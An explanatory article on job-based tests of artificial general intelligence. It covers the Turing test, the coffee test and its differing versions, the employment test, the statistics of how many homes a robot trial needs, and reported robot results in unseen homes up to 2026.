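# Tests of artificial general intelligence based on human work: the coffee test, the employment test and economic viability

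## What problem are job-based tests of AGI meant to solve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human ability. Unlike a narrow AI system that plays chess or reads X-rays, an AGI could do most of what people can do, including work its builders never prepared it for. Researchers and companies disagree about where narrow AI ends and AGI begins, and job-based tests are one way of trying to define that boundary. A machine passes such a test by doing a piece of ordinary human work, such as making coffee in a stranger's house or holding down a paid job, and proponents take this as the sign that it has general intelligence. Some also require the machine to do the work as cheaply as a person.

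### Why the term needs a test

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an attendee's account of a 2009 workshop, the new name was meant to separate the field's original ambition from the incremental software engineering that "AI" had come to mean.

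The difference is easy to see at the extremes. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with two IBM machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011 but wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. Engineers would have had to rewrite much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, which the paper compares to performing brain surgery on a person each time she meets a new kind of task.

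Systems between clearly narrow and clearly general AI are harder to classify. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wrote in 2013 that one of the most common objections he heard was that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss. In MIRI's *What is AGI?*, he responds partly by imagining a "Kludge AI" that a team builds by combining the best narrow programs of the day. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, which he points out is also true of most individual people. But the Kludge AI would lack the capacity to apply learning from one domain to another and to solve fairly arbitrary problems in fairly arbitrary surroundings. Nobody can tell whether a machine has that capacity just by looking at it.

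An operational definition avoids this problem by stating what to observe to decide whether the term applies. People with different theories of intelligence can still agree on whether a robot brought them a cup of coffee.

The lack of such a definition harms forecasts most. In 2009, researchers asked specialists at an AGI conference in Washington when AI would reach four milestones, including passing the Turing test. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a later review of that work, notes that "Turing test" had several meanings and that it is unclear which one the respondents had in mind. Two experts could therefore have given dates thirty years apart only because they were thinking of different tests.

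People who run forecasting questions deal with this by writing resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question, but even these need revision. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributed a definition of AGI to Matthew Barnett, who explained in the comments that it was out of date. He offered instead the fuller criteria of a newer question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which are detailed enough to specify what counts as a Turing test.

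Claims that AGI already exists raise the same difficulty with more money at stake. A company can make its claim true by choosing a definition of AGI that its system already meets. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes such claims as increasingly common and raises the question of whether anyone can agree on what they mean. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* calls AGI a term of hype.

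### The Turing test and the complaints against it

The best-known operational definition is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to settle "Can machines think?" by studying how people use the words, so he replaced the question with a game. In the version most people now know, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which.

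Whether a program passes the Turing test depends heavily on what "reliably" means. In June 2014 the organisers of a competition at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. According to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014), 30 judges held five-minute typed conversations, and a program had to fool them more than 30% of the time to pass. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped to excuse its odd answers. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) objected that Turing had in mind open-ended conversation in which judges do no better than chance, whereas the Reading judges had identified the program correctly almost 70% of the time. A contributor to *A computer that passed the Turing Test?* (2014), on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, argued that if the choice of persona can lower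 the standard that far, anyone can write a program whose replies match those of a sleeping human.

Participants in the AGI roadmap workshop, which Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, were looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but no hand-coded narrow program could. The Turing test was the classic candidate. According to the Foresight Institute account, it has many points in its favour but was criticised for setting the bar too high and for measuring the wrong thing, because the machine has to fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence.

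The complaint that the Turing test is too hard has held up poorly. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The complaint that the test rewards deception has held up much better. In Turing's own sample exchange, the interrogator asks about the length of a player's hair. A machine has no hair, so it would lose if it answered honestly. Skill at this kind of deception has little to do with what most people want to know about AI, so developers who train for it are training the wrong skill.

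*If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports other criticisms of the Turing test, including that it is too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world.

Job-based tests are an attractive replacement for the Turing test because the machine does not have to deceive anyone. A robot can make a householder coffee without being mistaken for a person, and an employer can inspect a set of accounts without wondering who or what prepared them. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, the key question changes from whether an AI can think to whether it can hold down a job. Job-based tests are as behavioural as Turing's, though, so they do not answer the objection that his test is too behavioural.

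### Muehlhauser's four tests

Muehlhauser's 2013 article sets out four operational definitions in what he calls "(apparent) increasing order of difficulty":

1. The Turing test, in the version of the $100,000 Loebner Prize. Muehlhauser expected the rules to require a program to fool half the judges over 30 minutes of free conversation while also interpreting sound and images.
2. The coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house.
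3. The robot college student test.
4. The employment test, which Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2005 and which concerns the share of human jobs that machines could do.

To pass Goertzel's college student test, a robot must enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students and get its degree. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, add that the university must judge the robot exactly as it would judge a human. The test is appealing because the examiners already exist and AI researchers did not design the examinations. A degree also takes years and covers a wide range of material.

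The weakness of Goertzel's robot college student test is that it doesn't specify the subject or the university, and degrees differ enormously in what they demand. It is also unclear how much the word "robot" matters, since a student on an online course doesn't have to attend in person. The 2009 workshop considered a less demanding high-school scenario, in which the machine appears in class as an avatar on a screen and hidden staff may handle its seeing and hearing if necessary.

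Loose rules can lead to exaggerated claims here too. McKensie (2017) reported in *Bina48 the Android Goes to College* that a robot had "completed" a course in the philosophy of love at a Californian university, where it joined class discussions, gave a presentation with a student partner and took part in a debate. This was a single course rather than a degree, and taking part in class doesn't mean the robot was marked like the other students.

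Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that the designers of human tests assume that everyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. A law student who passes a contracts exam can almost certainly also read a bus timetable, but an examiner can't assume the same of a machine that passes.

Muehlhauser's ordering is only partly supported. There is some logic to ranking the employment test as harder than the coffee test. Adams and colleagues describe the coffee test as a single special case of the employment test, so a machine that could do the whole range of human jobs should also be able to make coffee. Foresight Institute's *AI*, a post on the state of the technology, also treats Nilsson's full employment test as the harder of the two. Ranking the college test above the coffee test has no such support, because a degree mostly requires abstract knowledge while making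 coffee mostly requires manual skill, and a machine might be far ahead on either. Muehlhauser was right to hedge the whole list with "apparent" and "probably".

Researchers have also disagreed about what kind of test the coffee test is. Goertzel and Wigmore put graduation and the Turing test among the reasonable markers of finished, human-level AGI, but put making coffee among the tests of partial progress. Some researchers think these partial tests capture the heart of the problem, while others think a narrow system built for the purpose could "game" them. The roadmap paper, which Goertzel co-wrote a year later, presents the same task as demanding enough to be a Turing test for machines with bodies.

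In their 2011 essay, Goertzel and Wigmore also offer a hypothesis about why tests of partial progress might always disappoint. Suppose a general intelligence needs ten components working together and can do very little with six of them. Then a small special-purpose program will beat the six-component system on any single task, but its success won't show how close anyone is to building all ten. The history of chess programs fits this hypothesis. Muehlhauser quotes the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his co-authors, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Successful chess machines were later built, but their ability was limited to chess.

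### Tasks, jobs and what employers do

Muehlhauser himself leaned towards the employment test. Anyone who follows him has to be careful with some everyday words.

A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can check, such as brewing a pot of coffee or matching an invoice to a payment. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to handle, and it usually includes noticing what needs doing. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as all bookkeeping jobs. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. If a machine can do nineteen of a bookkeeper's twenty tasks but can't calm down an unpaid supplier, the employer still needs bookkeepers, though perhaps fewer. And a machine that works well in one office with tidy records may fail in another.

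Surveys of AI experts have used two separate milestones based on this difference. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

It also matters whether a claim concerns capability, economic viability or adoption. A machine is capable if it can do the work to an acceptable standard, viable if it can do so at a full cost no higher than a human worker's, and adopted if somebody has given it the work. A robot that takes forty minutes to make a decent cup of coffee, with an engineer standing by, is capable but not viable. A viable machine may still go unused because a regulator forbids it or customers prefer a person.

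People can also adopt machines that lack human-level skill. Davis observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so whether a machine has human-level abilities may be irrelevant to its usefulness. Nilsson thought many of today's jobs would probably disappear, as making buggy whips did, so he settled on testing whether machines have the *capability* to automate jobs, whether or not anyone uses them to do so.

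### Five questions to put to any of these tests

1. **How much work does it cover?** The coffee test covers one household chore. The employment test ranges over the economy. Wider coverage comes closer to what "general" means, and it also makes the test slower and dearer to run.

2. **Does the machine need a body?** The coffee test is impossible without one. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a trial that needs none: the machine trains for a role such as call-centre operator and then does the work as a remote employee would, with a computer but no webcam. The usual name for a system that a firm could hire on those terms is a drop-in remote worker.

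3. **Which human sets the standard?** A ten-year-old can make coffee, while the call-centre trial sets the machine against a skilled worker. Muehlhauser admits that a long list of vocational examinations would be a little unfair, since he doubts that any single person could pass them all.

4. **Does cost count?** Muehlhauser's descriptions of his four tests set no price. Other proposals use a minimum-wage criterion, under which the machine must either cost no more than the minimum wage per hour of work or earn at least that much. To compare costs fairly one needs a common unit, the human-equivalent hour, which is the amount of accepted work that a competent person does in an hour.

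5. **What evidence settles the matter?** A company's video, an examiner's mark and a year of payroll records are very different things. Adams and colleagues warn that unless researchers specify the machine, its task and its surroundings, they may end up with a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat. With robots, two details decide a great deal. One is whether the home was an unseen home, meaning one that supplied no data for training or programming the robot. The other is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, so that the skill on display is the operator's.

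## What exactly does the coffee test require?

The coffee test began as an example that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak gave in a 2007 interview of something no robot would ever do. A participant in the 2009 Tennessee workshop turned it into a procedure, and the roadmap paper printed an edited version in 2012. People today often cite a one-sentence summary that omits nearly all of the conditions. A robot could therefore pass one version and fail another in the same kitchen, so a claim that a robot has passed means little unless we know which version it passed.

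### From a prediction to a procedure

Muehlhauser's article for MIRI traces the prediction to a PC World piece of July 19, 2007, in which Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. A blog post from four days later, Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), quotes him at greater length. When the interviewer asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, Wozniak replied that it was, but very slowly, and that each robot would be good at a single task, "but we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never."

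His reason was that the chore takes a lot of learning. He thought a person spends 10 or 20 years learning everything it involves, and a robot would have to go through the same process: see its way to the house, open the door properly, take a wrong turn, go back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be a coffee machine. He believed that nobody could program all this and that the robot would have to learn it by watching people. The blogger found the argument vague, objecting that people find the kitchen in a friend's new house within seconds and that a task can be very complicated without being impossible to program.

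Wozniak made a forecast but set no conditions for proving him wrong. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist and writer, supplied them at the 2009 workshop and named the result the Wozniak test. In his account for the Foresight Institute, Hall describes the task as a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body. The phrase, Latin for "bridge of asses", is the traditional name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students failed to get past. A student who masters that theorem has only started on geometry, so the phrase suggests that the test is an entry requirement for AGI. But Hall also claimed that the test covered most of what AI lacked at the time.

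Hall co-wrote the 2012 paper with eleven others, and his text reappears there almost word for word. Adams and colleagues replaced his reference to the bridge of asses with a comparison to the Turing test, which makes a bigger claim about the same task.

The 2012 paper also changes what the robot must locate, from "coffee-making supplies and equipment" in Hall's version to *local* supplies and equipment. In 2009 Hall had remarked that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper than hand-coding the skills the chore needs. The 2012 paper omits this remark, and the word "local" makes it clear that the robot must use what it finds in the house.

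Wozniak later became more optimistic. According to Assembly's *What Does the Woz Want*, he expected humanoid robots to become common in homes and factories, and he challenged entrepreneurs to build one that could walk into his own house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee. His house would be a much easier test than an unfamiliar one, since a team could prepare for it.

### The 2012 version, step by step

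The fullest published version is the one in the roadmap paper. Adams and colleagues describe a single visit:

1. The team puts the robot at the door of a typical house or apartment. The robot must find a doorbell or knocker, or simply knock.
2. When the householder answers, the robot explains itself, and it enters once the householder has invited it in.
3. The robot finds the kitchen.
4. It finds the household's own coffee and the equipment for making it.
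5. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
6. It serves the coffee in some other room.

Most of these steps have little to do with brewing. At the door, the robot must speak well enough to explain an odd errand to someone who may not have expected a machine. In the kitchen, it needs vision to recognise objects it has never seen before and enough control of its hands to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup, correcting the movement as it goes. If it serves the coffee in another room, it must also carry a full, hot cup through a doorway. The paper also stresses planning, from the path of an arm to the order of the brewing steps.

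They consider coordination the main advance. In ordinary robotics research, somebody defines the problem beforehand, such as picking up a cup, but the robot in the stranger's house has to identify problems itself. If the jar is empty, the robot has to notice that this is a problem before it can look for another one.

The robot may ask the householder questions but may not receive any physical help. The householder must have agreed to host the test but have no other connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. A colleague might otherwise leave the coffee on the counter or phrase every answer in words the robot is sure to understand.

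The robot has to ask at least some questions, since it can't see whether somebody takes sugar, but the paper sets no limit on them. A robot could ask where the coffee is, which machine to use, which button starts it and how many spoonfuls to put in. The householder would then be doing much of the finding and figuring out, while the robot carried out instructions. That would still take impressive manipulation, but it wouldn't show that the robot could work out an unfamiliar kitchen alone. The test clearly allows some help of this kind, because one of the paper's examples is a householder pointing to the cabinet that holds the coffee.

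The robot may also know a good deal before it arrives. Adams and colleagues accept that its builders might give it a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured. They doubt only that anyone could program the movements for each one in advance, because kitchens and containers vary so much.

The paper then gives five examples of what a tester might look for during the visit:

- The householder gestures towards the kitchen. The robot must understand whether to go along the path indicated or to follow the householder, and when each is appropriate.
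- The robot must finish without colliding with people, walls, furniture or pets.
- It must recognise, and respond suitably to, having knocked on the wrong door, finding nobody at home or not being welcome.
- It must cope with incomplete or substitute equipment. A drip pot works without its top, but a percolator doesn't.
- It may acquire that knowledge about pots by generalising from what it has observed in several relevant situations.

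Making coffee can require a lot of ordinary physical understanding, as the percolator shows. In a drip pot, water runs down through the ground coffee. A percolator forces hot water up a tube so that it falls back over the grounds, and without a lid, some of it lands on the stove. A person who has never thought about this can usually work it out by looking at the two pots. The paper suggests that a robot might need to simulate the physics.

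The example about unwelcoming householders creates a scoring problem. A robot that knocks on the wrong door, apologises and leaves has behaved correctly but hasn't made coffee. The tester could count the visit as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and each choice gives a different success rate. The paper doesn't settle this. It offers the examples "for sake of brief illustration", so it is unclear whether a robot has to satisfy them to pass.

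The authors use a child as the human standard. They write that most 10-year-olds can make coffee reliably with a little experience, and that after a week of being shown how and practising in various homes with various methods, a 10-year-old could do it in "the vast majority of homes". Hall had given the same estimate in 2009, but introduced it with "I would guess", which the later paper leaves out. Neither text reports testing the estimate with children. The standard is also vague, because "the vast majority" could mean 80% of homes or 99%.

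Adams and colleagues describe their scenarios as a high-level overview and leave the performance measures for later work. They state that they are proposing a roadmap for researchers, not a contest, so it would be unfair to fault them for not writing detailed rules. The lack of such rules became a problem when other people began using the scenario to decide whether AGI had arrived.

### What the shorter versions drop

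Many readers know the coffee test in the wording Muehlhauser quotes in his MIRI article and attributes to Goertzel and co-authors. The machine must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee". This includes identifying the coffee machine, working out what its buttons do and finding the coffee in the cabinet.

The short version omits the door, the invitation, the householder's taste, the other room and the ban on physical help. It also narrows the setting from a typical house or apartment anywhere to an average American house, and its mention of buttons suggests an electric machine rather than a stovetop percolator. But it is stricter in one respect, because the robot has to *figure out* the buttons and *find* the coffee, which leaves less room for getting the answers from the householder.

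The Queensland Brain Institute calls the test a well-known benchmark in robotics research and shortens it even further, to the question of whether a robot can make coffee in a house that is new to it. This question describes the goal adequately, but it lacks the fixed procedure and score that researchers normally expect of a benchmark so that laboratories can compare their results.

The most detailed rules since 2012 come from a prediction market, where the wording decides who wins money or play money. Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing...* incorrectly credits Wozniak with proposing the coffee test as a benchmark. The wording probably comes from Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the LessWrong exchange about definitions of AGI. A parody, Manifold's *Will a human be created that is capable of passing...*, opens with an apology to one of his markets and repeats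 nearly the same introduction. It notes that no human has been shown to pass, which is a real weakness of these versions of the test, since none comes with a measured human result.

For the real question to resolve as "yes", somebody must publicly and credibly document a robot that does four things before January 1, 2029:

- It enters an unfamiliar home, locates the kitchen and navigates autonomously, avoiding obstacles and adapting to different lighting and surfaces.
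- It identifies and handles kitchen tools, appliances and ingredients, such as coffee makers, filters, grinders and kettles.
- It follows a sensible sequence of steps and adjusts to variations in the equipment.
- It produces a properly prepared cup of coffee in no more than 20 minutes.

A public report must describe the robot's design and performance and give the time taken, and a scientific journal or a relevant media outlet must cover the findings. Adams and colleagues asked for none of this evidence, and requiring it improves on their version.

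| Condition | Adams and colleagues | Short version quoted by MIRI | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Typical house or apartment | Average American house | Unfamiliar home |
| Householder unconnected with the team | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Knocking and waiting for an invitation | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Questions to the householder | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
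| Physical help | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Coffee to the householder's taste | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Serving in another room | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Time limit | None | None | 20 minutes |
| Published evidence | None required | None required | Report plus journal or media coverage |

The market's rules therefore leave out the social part of the visit. A robot could satisfy them by letting itself into an empty house, brewing a pot of black coffee and leaving it on the counter. The same robot would fail the 2012 version as soon as it let itself in.

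The market's rules are also unclear about whether a video of one successful visit would be enough. A robot can hardly adapt to "different" lighting or "variations" in equipment during one visit to one kitchen, which suggests that several homes are needed. The fourth condition, however, refers to a single cup.

### What nobody has fixed

No version of the test defines *unfamiliar*, its most important word. The robot may never have entered the house, but its builders may have photographed the kitchen, trained it in the flat next door or collected data in a hundred identical apartments. Muehlhauser similarly writes that an AI researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, but that Google got its car to work partly by mapping almost every road in the country in great detail beforehand.

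Traders on Manifold have run into the same difficulty. One took the launch of a household robot as a sign that a robot would pass the test in 2026. Someone complained in reply that the company was gathering training data in its first customers' homes. The written rules don't make clear whether that would disqualify a robot, in those homes or in any others. The cleanest solution is to require that the test take place in an unseen home.

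The rules on remote help are also unclear. The 2012 paper bars physical assistance, but that might not cover a person who steers the robot's arms from another city, since that person never touches anything in the house. This gap is probably unintended, and a careful tester would explicitly rule out teleoperation. The market's rules use the word "autonomously" only for moving through the home. Read literally, they would allow a robot to walk to the kitchen by itself and then have a remote operator control its hands, although the introduction makes clear that the question is about autonomous robots.

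The test also leaves open what kind of coffee the robot must make. Instant coffee requires only boiling water and stirring, while grinding whole beans by hand and brewing them in a stovetop pot would challenge many adults. A team that can choose the homes can therefore choose how hard the test is. Some homes have no coffee, and no version of the test specifies what the robot should do there.

Only the market sets a time limit. It allows 20 minutes, which its rules describe as comparable to an average human. *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a LessWrong post about making coffee under the direction of Anthropic's language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet, guesses that an experienced person would need about 7 minutes in an unfamiliar house, getting the milk and sugar ready while the kettle boils. If this one writer's guess is roughly right, the limit is almost three times as long as a person needs.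 The rules don't specify whether the clock starts at the front door or in the kitchen.

The same post counts three mistakes by Claude that a human had to correct, and says that a robot butler that typically made even one of them would be unemployable. The coffee still got made, because the exercise continued until it succeeded. Whether such an attempt passes therefore depends on whether the tester judges only the final cup or records a failure at the first serious mistake.

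The test also covers accidents only partly. The 2012 examples rule out collisions with furniture and pets, but not a dropped mug, a flooded counter or a burner left on. A householder would care far more about the burner than about the taste of the coffee. No version limits the cost of the robot or of the engineers who prepare it and stand by during the visit.

### How many homes would be enough?

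None of the versions specifies a number of homes or a required success rate, and the two should be set together. Suppose a robot would succeed in a share *p* of all homes. If testers choose the homes at random and the visits are independent, its chance of succeeding in *n* homes in a row is *p*ⁿ.

Now suppose the robot makes coffee in ten homes out of ten. This looks like perfection, but a mediocre robot can have a lucky run. To find out how mediocre it might be, take the success rate at which a run of ten would happen only 5% of the time:

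*p*¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

Ten successes in ten homes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot's success rate is above about 74%. A robot that fails in one home out of four could still produce this result. By the same calculation, one success in one home shows only that the success rate is above 5%.

The same calculation can be reversed to find the number of homes needed to establish a chosen success rate. Establishing a rate of 95% takes 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, while 58 is just too few, at about 0.051. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one failure, the number of homes rises to 93.

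| Success rate to be shown, with 95% confidence | Homes needed with no failures | Homes needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

If "the vast majority of homes" means at least 90%, a robot would have to make coffee in 29 homes without failing to show that it had reached the 10-year-old's level. At the market's limit of 20 minutes a visit, even 59 homes would take less than 20 hours, plus travel. A company that hopes to sell household robots could manage that.

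However, the no-failure version would often fail a good robot. A robot that succeeds in 99% of homes would get through 59 in a row only about 55% of the time. With 93 homes and one failure allowed, it would pass about 76% of the time. The extra visits make a good robot less likely to fail through bad luck, without lowering the standard.

All of these figures assume that the homes are chosen at random. Hall's follow-up Foresight Institute post, *Robo habilis*, describes the test as making coffee in "any randomly-chosen home", but the 2012 paper requires only a typical home whose owner has agreed. People who volunteer to let a robot into the kitchen probably have more space and less clutter than people who refuse. Making 59 cups in the same kitchen would not be a substitute for testing in different homes, because the result would apply only to that kitchen.

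The figures also assume that the testers report every attempt. If a robot succeeds in only one home out of five, its makers have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten homes, and they can publish only the video of that visit. Manifold's rules require a report on the robot's performance during the test, but not a count of earlier failures. A tester can prevent this selective reporting by announcing the list of homes before the first visit and publishing every result.

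## How well do robots now do household tasks in homes they have never seen?

No robot had credibly passed the coffee test by December 2026. Robots can make espresso with a machine they have practised on, and they can do chores in homes they have never entered, but no developer appears to have published a success rate for making coffee in an unseen home. The nearest result comes from the company Figure, whose humanoid robot completed 56% of its attempts at three other chores across 30 unseen homes. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), an investment blog post from July, treated the test as unpassed. In December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) presented robots' ability to fold a single towel as news.

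### From camera images to movements

Most of the robots discussed here use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to connect pictures and text from the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Suppose somebody tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink:

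1. The model receives the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction.
2. It writes a short description of the next subtask, such as "pick up the cup".
3. Using the images and that subtask, it generates a short sequence of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and speeds for the wheels. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps until they form a plausible movement.
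4. Simple controllers drive the motors towards these targets, which change 50 times a second.
5. The cameras take new images and the cycle repeats. The model picks a new subtask less often than it picks a new movement.

No separate software plans the arm's path or checks for collisions, so the arm avoids an open cupboard door only if the model has learned to.

The model's choice can be written as a product of two probabilities, where *o* is what the robot observes, *ℓ* the instruction, *s* the subtask and *a* the movement:

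P(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = P(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*) × P(*a* | *o*, *s*)

The first factor is the probability of choosing a subtask, given the scene and the instruction. The second is the probability of making a particular movement, given the scene and the subtask. A robot can therefore fail by choosing the wrong subtask or by carrying out the right one badly.

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. Training adjusts the network so that, given the same images and instruction, it becomes more likely to produce the movement in the recording. The number of homes matters because a network trained on only one kitchen can do well by memorising where the sink is. Memorising stops working with a hundred kitchens, so the network does better if it learns what sinks look like. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday Robotics, a home robot company, similarly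 distinguishes between learning structure that transfers to a new home and exploiting familiarity with an old one.

Black and colleagues trained versions of their model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations to test how the number of locations affects performance. They gave every version the same number of distinct training samples to keep the amount of data constant. Average performance in mock homes that were new to the robot generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes.

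The model needed more than training data from many homes. In the first phase of training the full model, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including robots fixed to tables, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures from the web. Without all these other sources, even a model that had trained in the test homes did significantly worse. Web pictures helped most when the robot had to pick up a kind of object missing from its robot data.

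### Chores in unseen homes

For their most realistic evaluation, Black and colleagues took wheeled, two-armed robots into three real homes that were new to them. The robots put items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. A person gave one general command, and the robot's AI model chose the steps. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The team averaged the results of ten trials for each task in each setting.

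The robots made consistent progress in all three homes, but the scoring gave partial credit. Putting half the dishes in the sink, for example, earned about 50%, so the average score doesn't show how often the robots finished a task. Partial credit is reasonable for tidying, since a partly tidied kitchen is still an improvement. It is less suitable for the coffee test, because a robot that does everything except switch on the kettle hasn't made any coffee.

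The robot's failures would also matter in a coffee test. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and some cabinets were physically hard for it to open. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. The researchers also say the model's short memory limits it on tasks that involve moving between rooms or remembering where things are stored, and the coffee test involves both.

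Developers have since worked on memory. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a system that gives its models long-term and short-term memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. Canberk's team at Sunday instead used 3D scans of more than 500 homes and over 10,000 hours of navigation data to train a robot that keeps a map of the home available while it works.

Figure's trials, which the company published on September 17, 2026, covered far more homes. A humanoid robot running a model called Helix 2.5 tidied living rooms, folded towels and put them away, and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure collected no data in these homes, did not adjust the model between them and reported that the robot recovered from mistakes without direct human intervention. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed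 the whole task, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Under that rule, the robot succeeded 56% of the time. An otherwise comparable model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time. That large difference supports the view that broad training data helps robots in new places. But the robot had practised these three chores elsewhere, so the trials don't show that it could do a chore it had never trained for.

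These are the company's own figures and have not been independently reviewed, and none of the three chores involves hot water or an unfamiliar appliance. A 56% success rate would also be too low for any serious version of the coffee test. Showing even a 50% success rate takes successes in five homes in a row, which a robot that made coffee successfully 56% of the time would achieve only about 6% of the time (0.56⁵ ≈ 0.055).

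Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that HALO, a system that Apple trained in 1,000 virtual homes, achieved a higher figure, 91%, in real interiors that were new to the robot. These percentages can be used to rank the two systems only if their tasks were equally demanding, since crossing an unfamiliar bedroom, for example, is much easier than making the bed in it.

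### Coffee on a familiar machine

The best measured coffee result came in November 2025, seven months after π0.5. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had a pair of robot arms make double espressos on a commercial machine. The robot had to pick up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee), grind beans into it, press the grounds down, lock it into the machine, bring over a cup, brew the espresso and serve it. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee.

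The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the team ran it for 13 hours straight. It reached this level through practice:

1. The team first trained the model on demonstrations of espresso making.
2. The robot then made its own attempts. An expert watched some of them and could take over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
3. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.
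4. A second network learned from these labels to estimate how many steps remained before success. The software used its estimates to mark each action as positive or negative, depending on how much it improved the robot's prospects. It always marked human corrections as positive.
5. The team retrained the VLA on all the attempts, good and bad, with the marks attached. When the robot went back to work, the software asked the model for positive actions.

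Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos per hour and cut the failure rate by about half.

This is strong evidence that a robot can handle the physical work of brewing. It covers little else in the coffee test, because the arms stood in one place and the robot had practised the exact task the team scored. The robot did not have to find a kitchen, search for coffee or figure out how an unfamiliar machine worked. The same researchers had the robot fold laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, but they report no such trial for coffee.

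Other robots have made coffee in demonstrations. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday, making an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, from filling the portafilter to handing over the cup. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reported in 2025 that a robot arm had made coffee in a laboratory, using the language model GPT-4 to break a person's request into steps. Neither demonstration measured how often the robot succeeds in homes it has never seen.

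Physical Intelligence's next model came closer to meeting the part of the coffee test that involves figuring out the machine. *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that follows open-ended instructions in unseen kitchens and bedrooms and uses appliances that are new to it, such as an air fryer, which it loads with a sweet potato. The company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), calls this the "first signs" of an ability to recombine skills from different tasks. The company also claims that a single π0.7 model matches the separately trained π∗0.6 models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

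In an early air fryer experiment, the robot succeeded only 5% of the time. A researcher then spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions, and success rose to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can*. The robot also succeeded when a person talked it through the task step by step. This matters for the coffee test because a householder would probably not spend half an hour rewording a request for coffee. The 5% may therefore be closer to the success rate a householder would get, though a single early experiment can't settle that.

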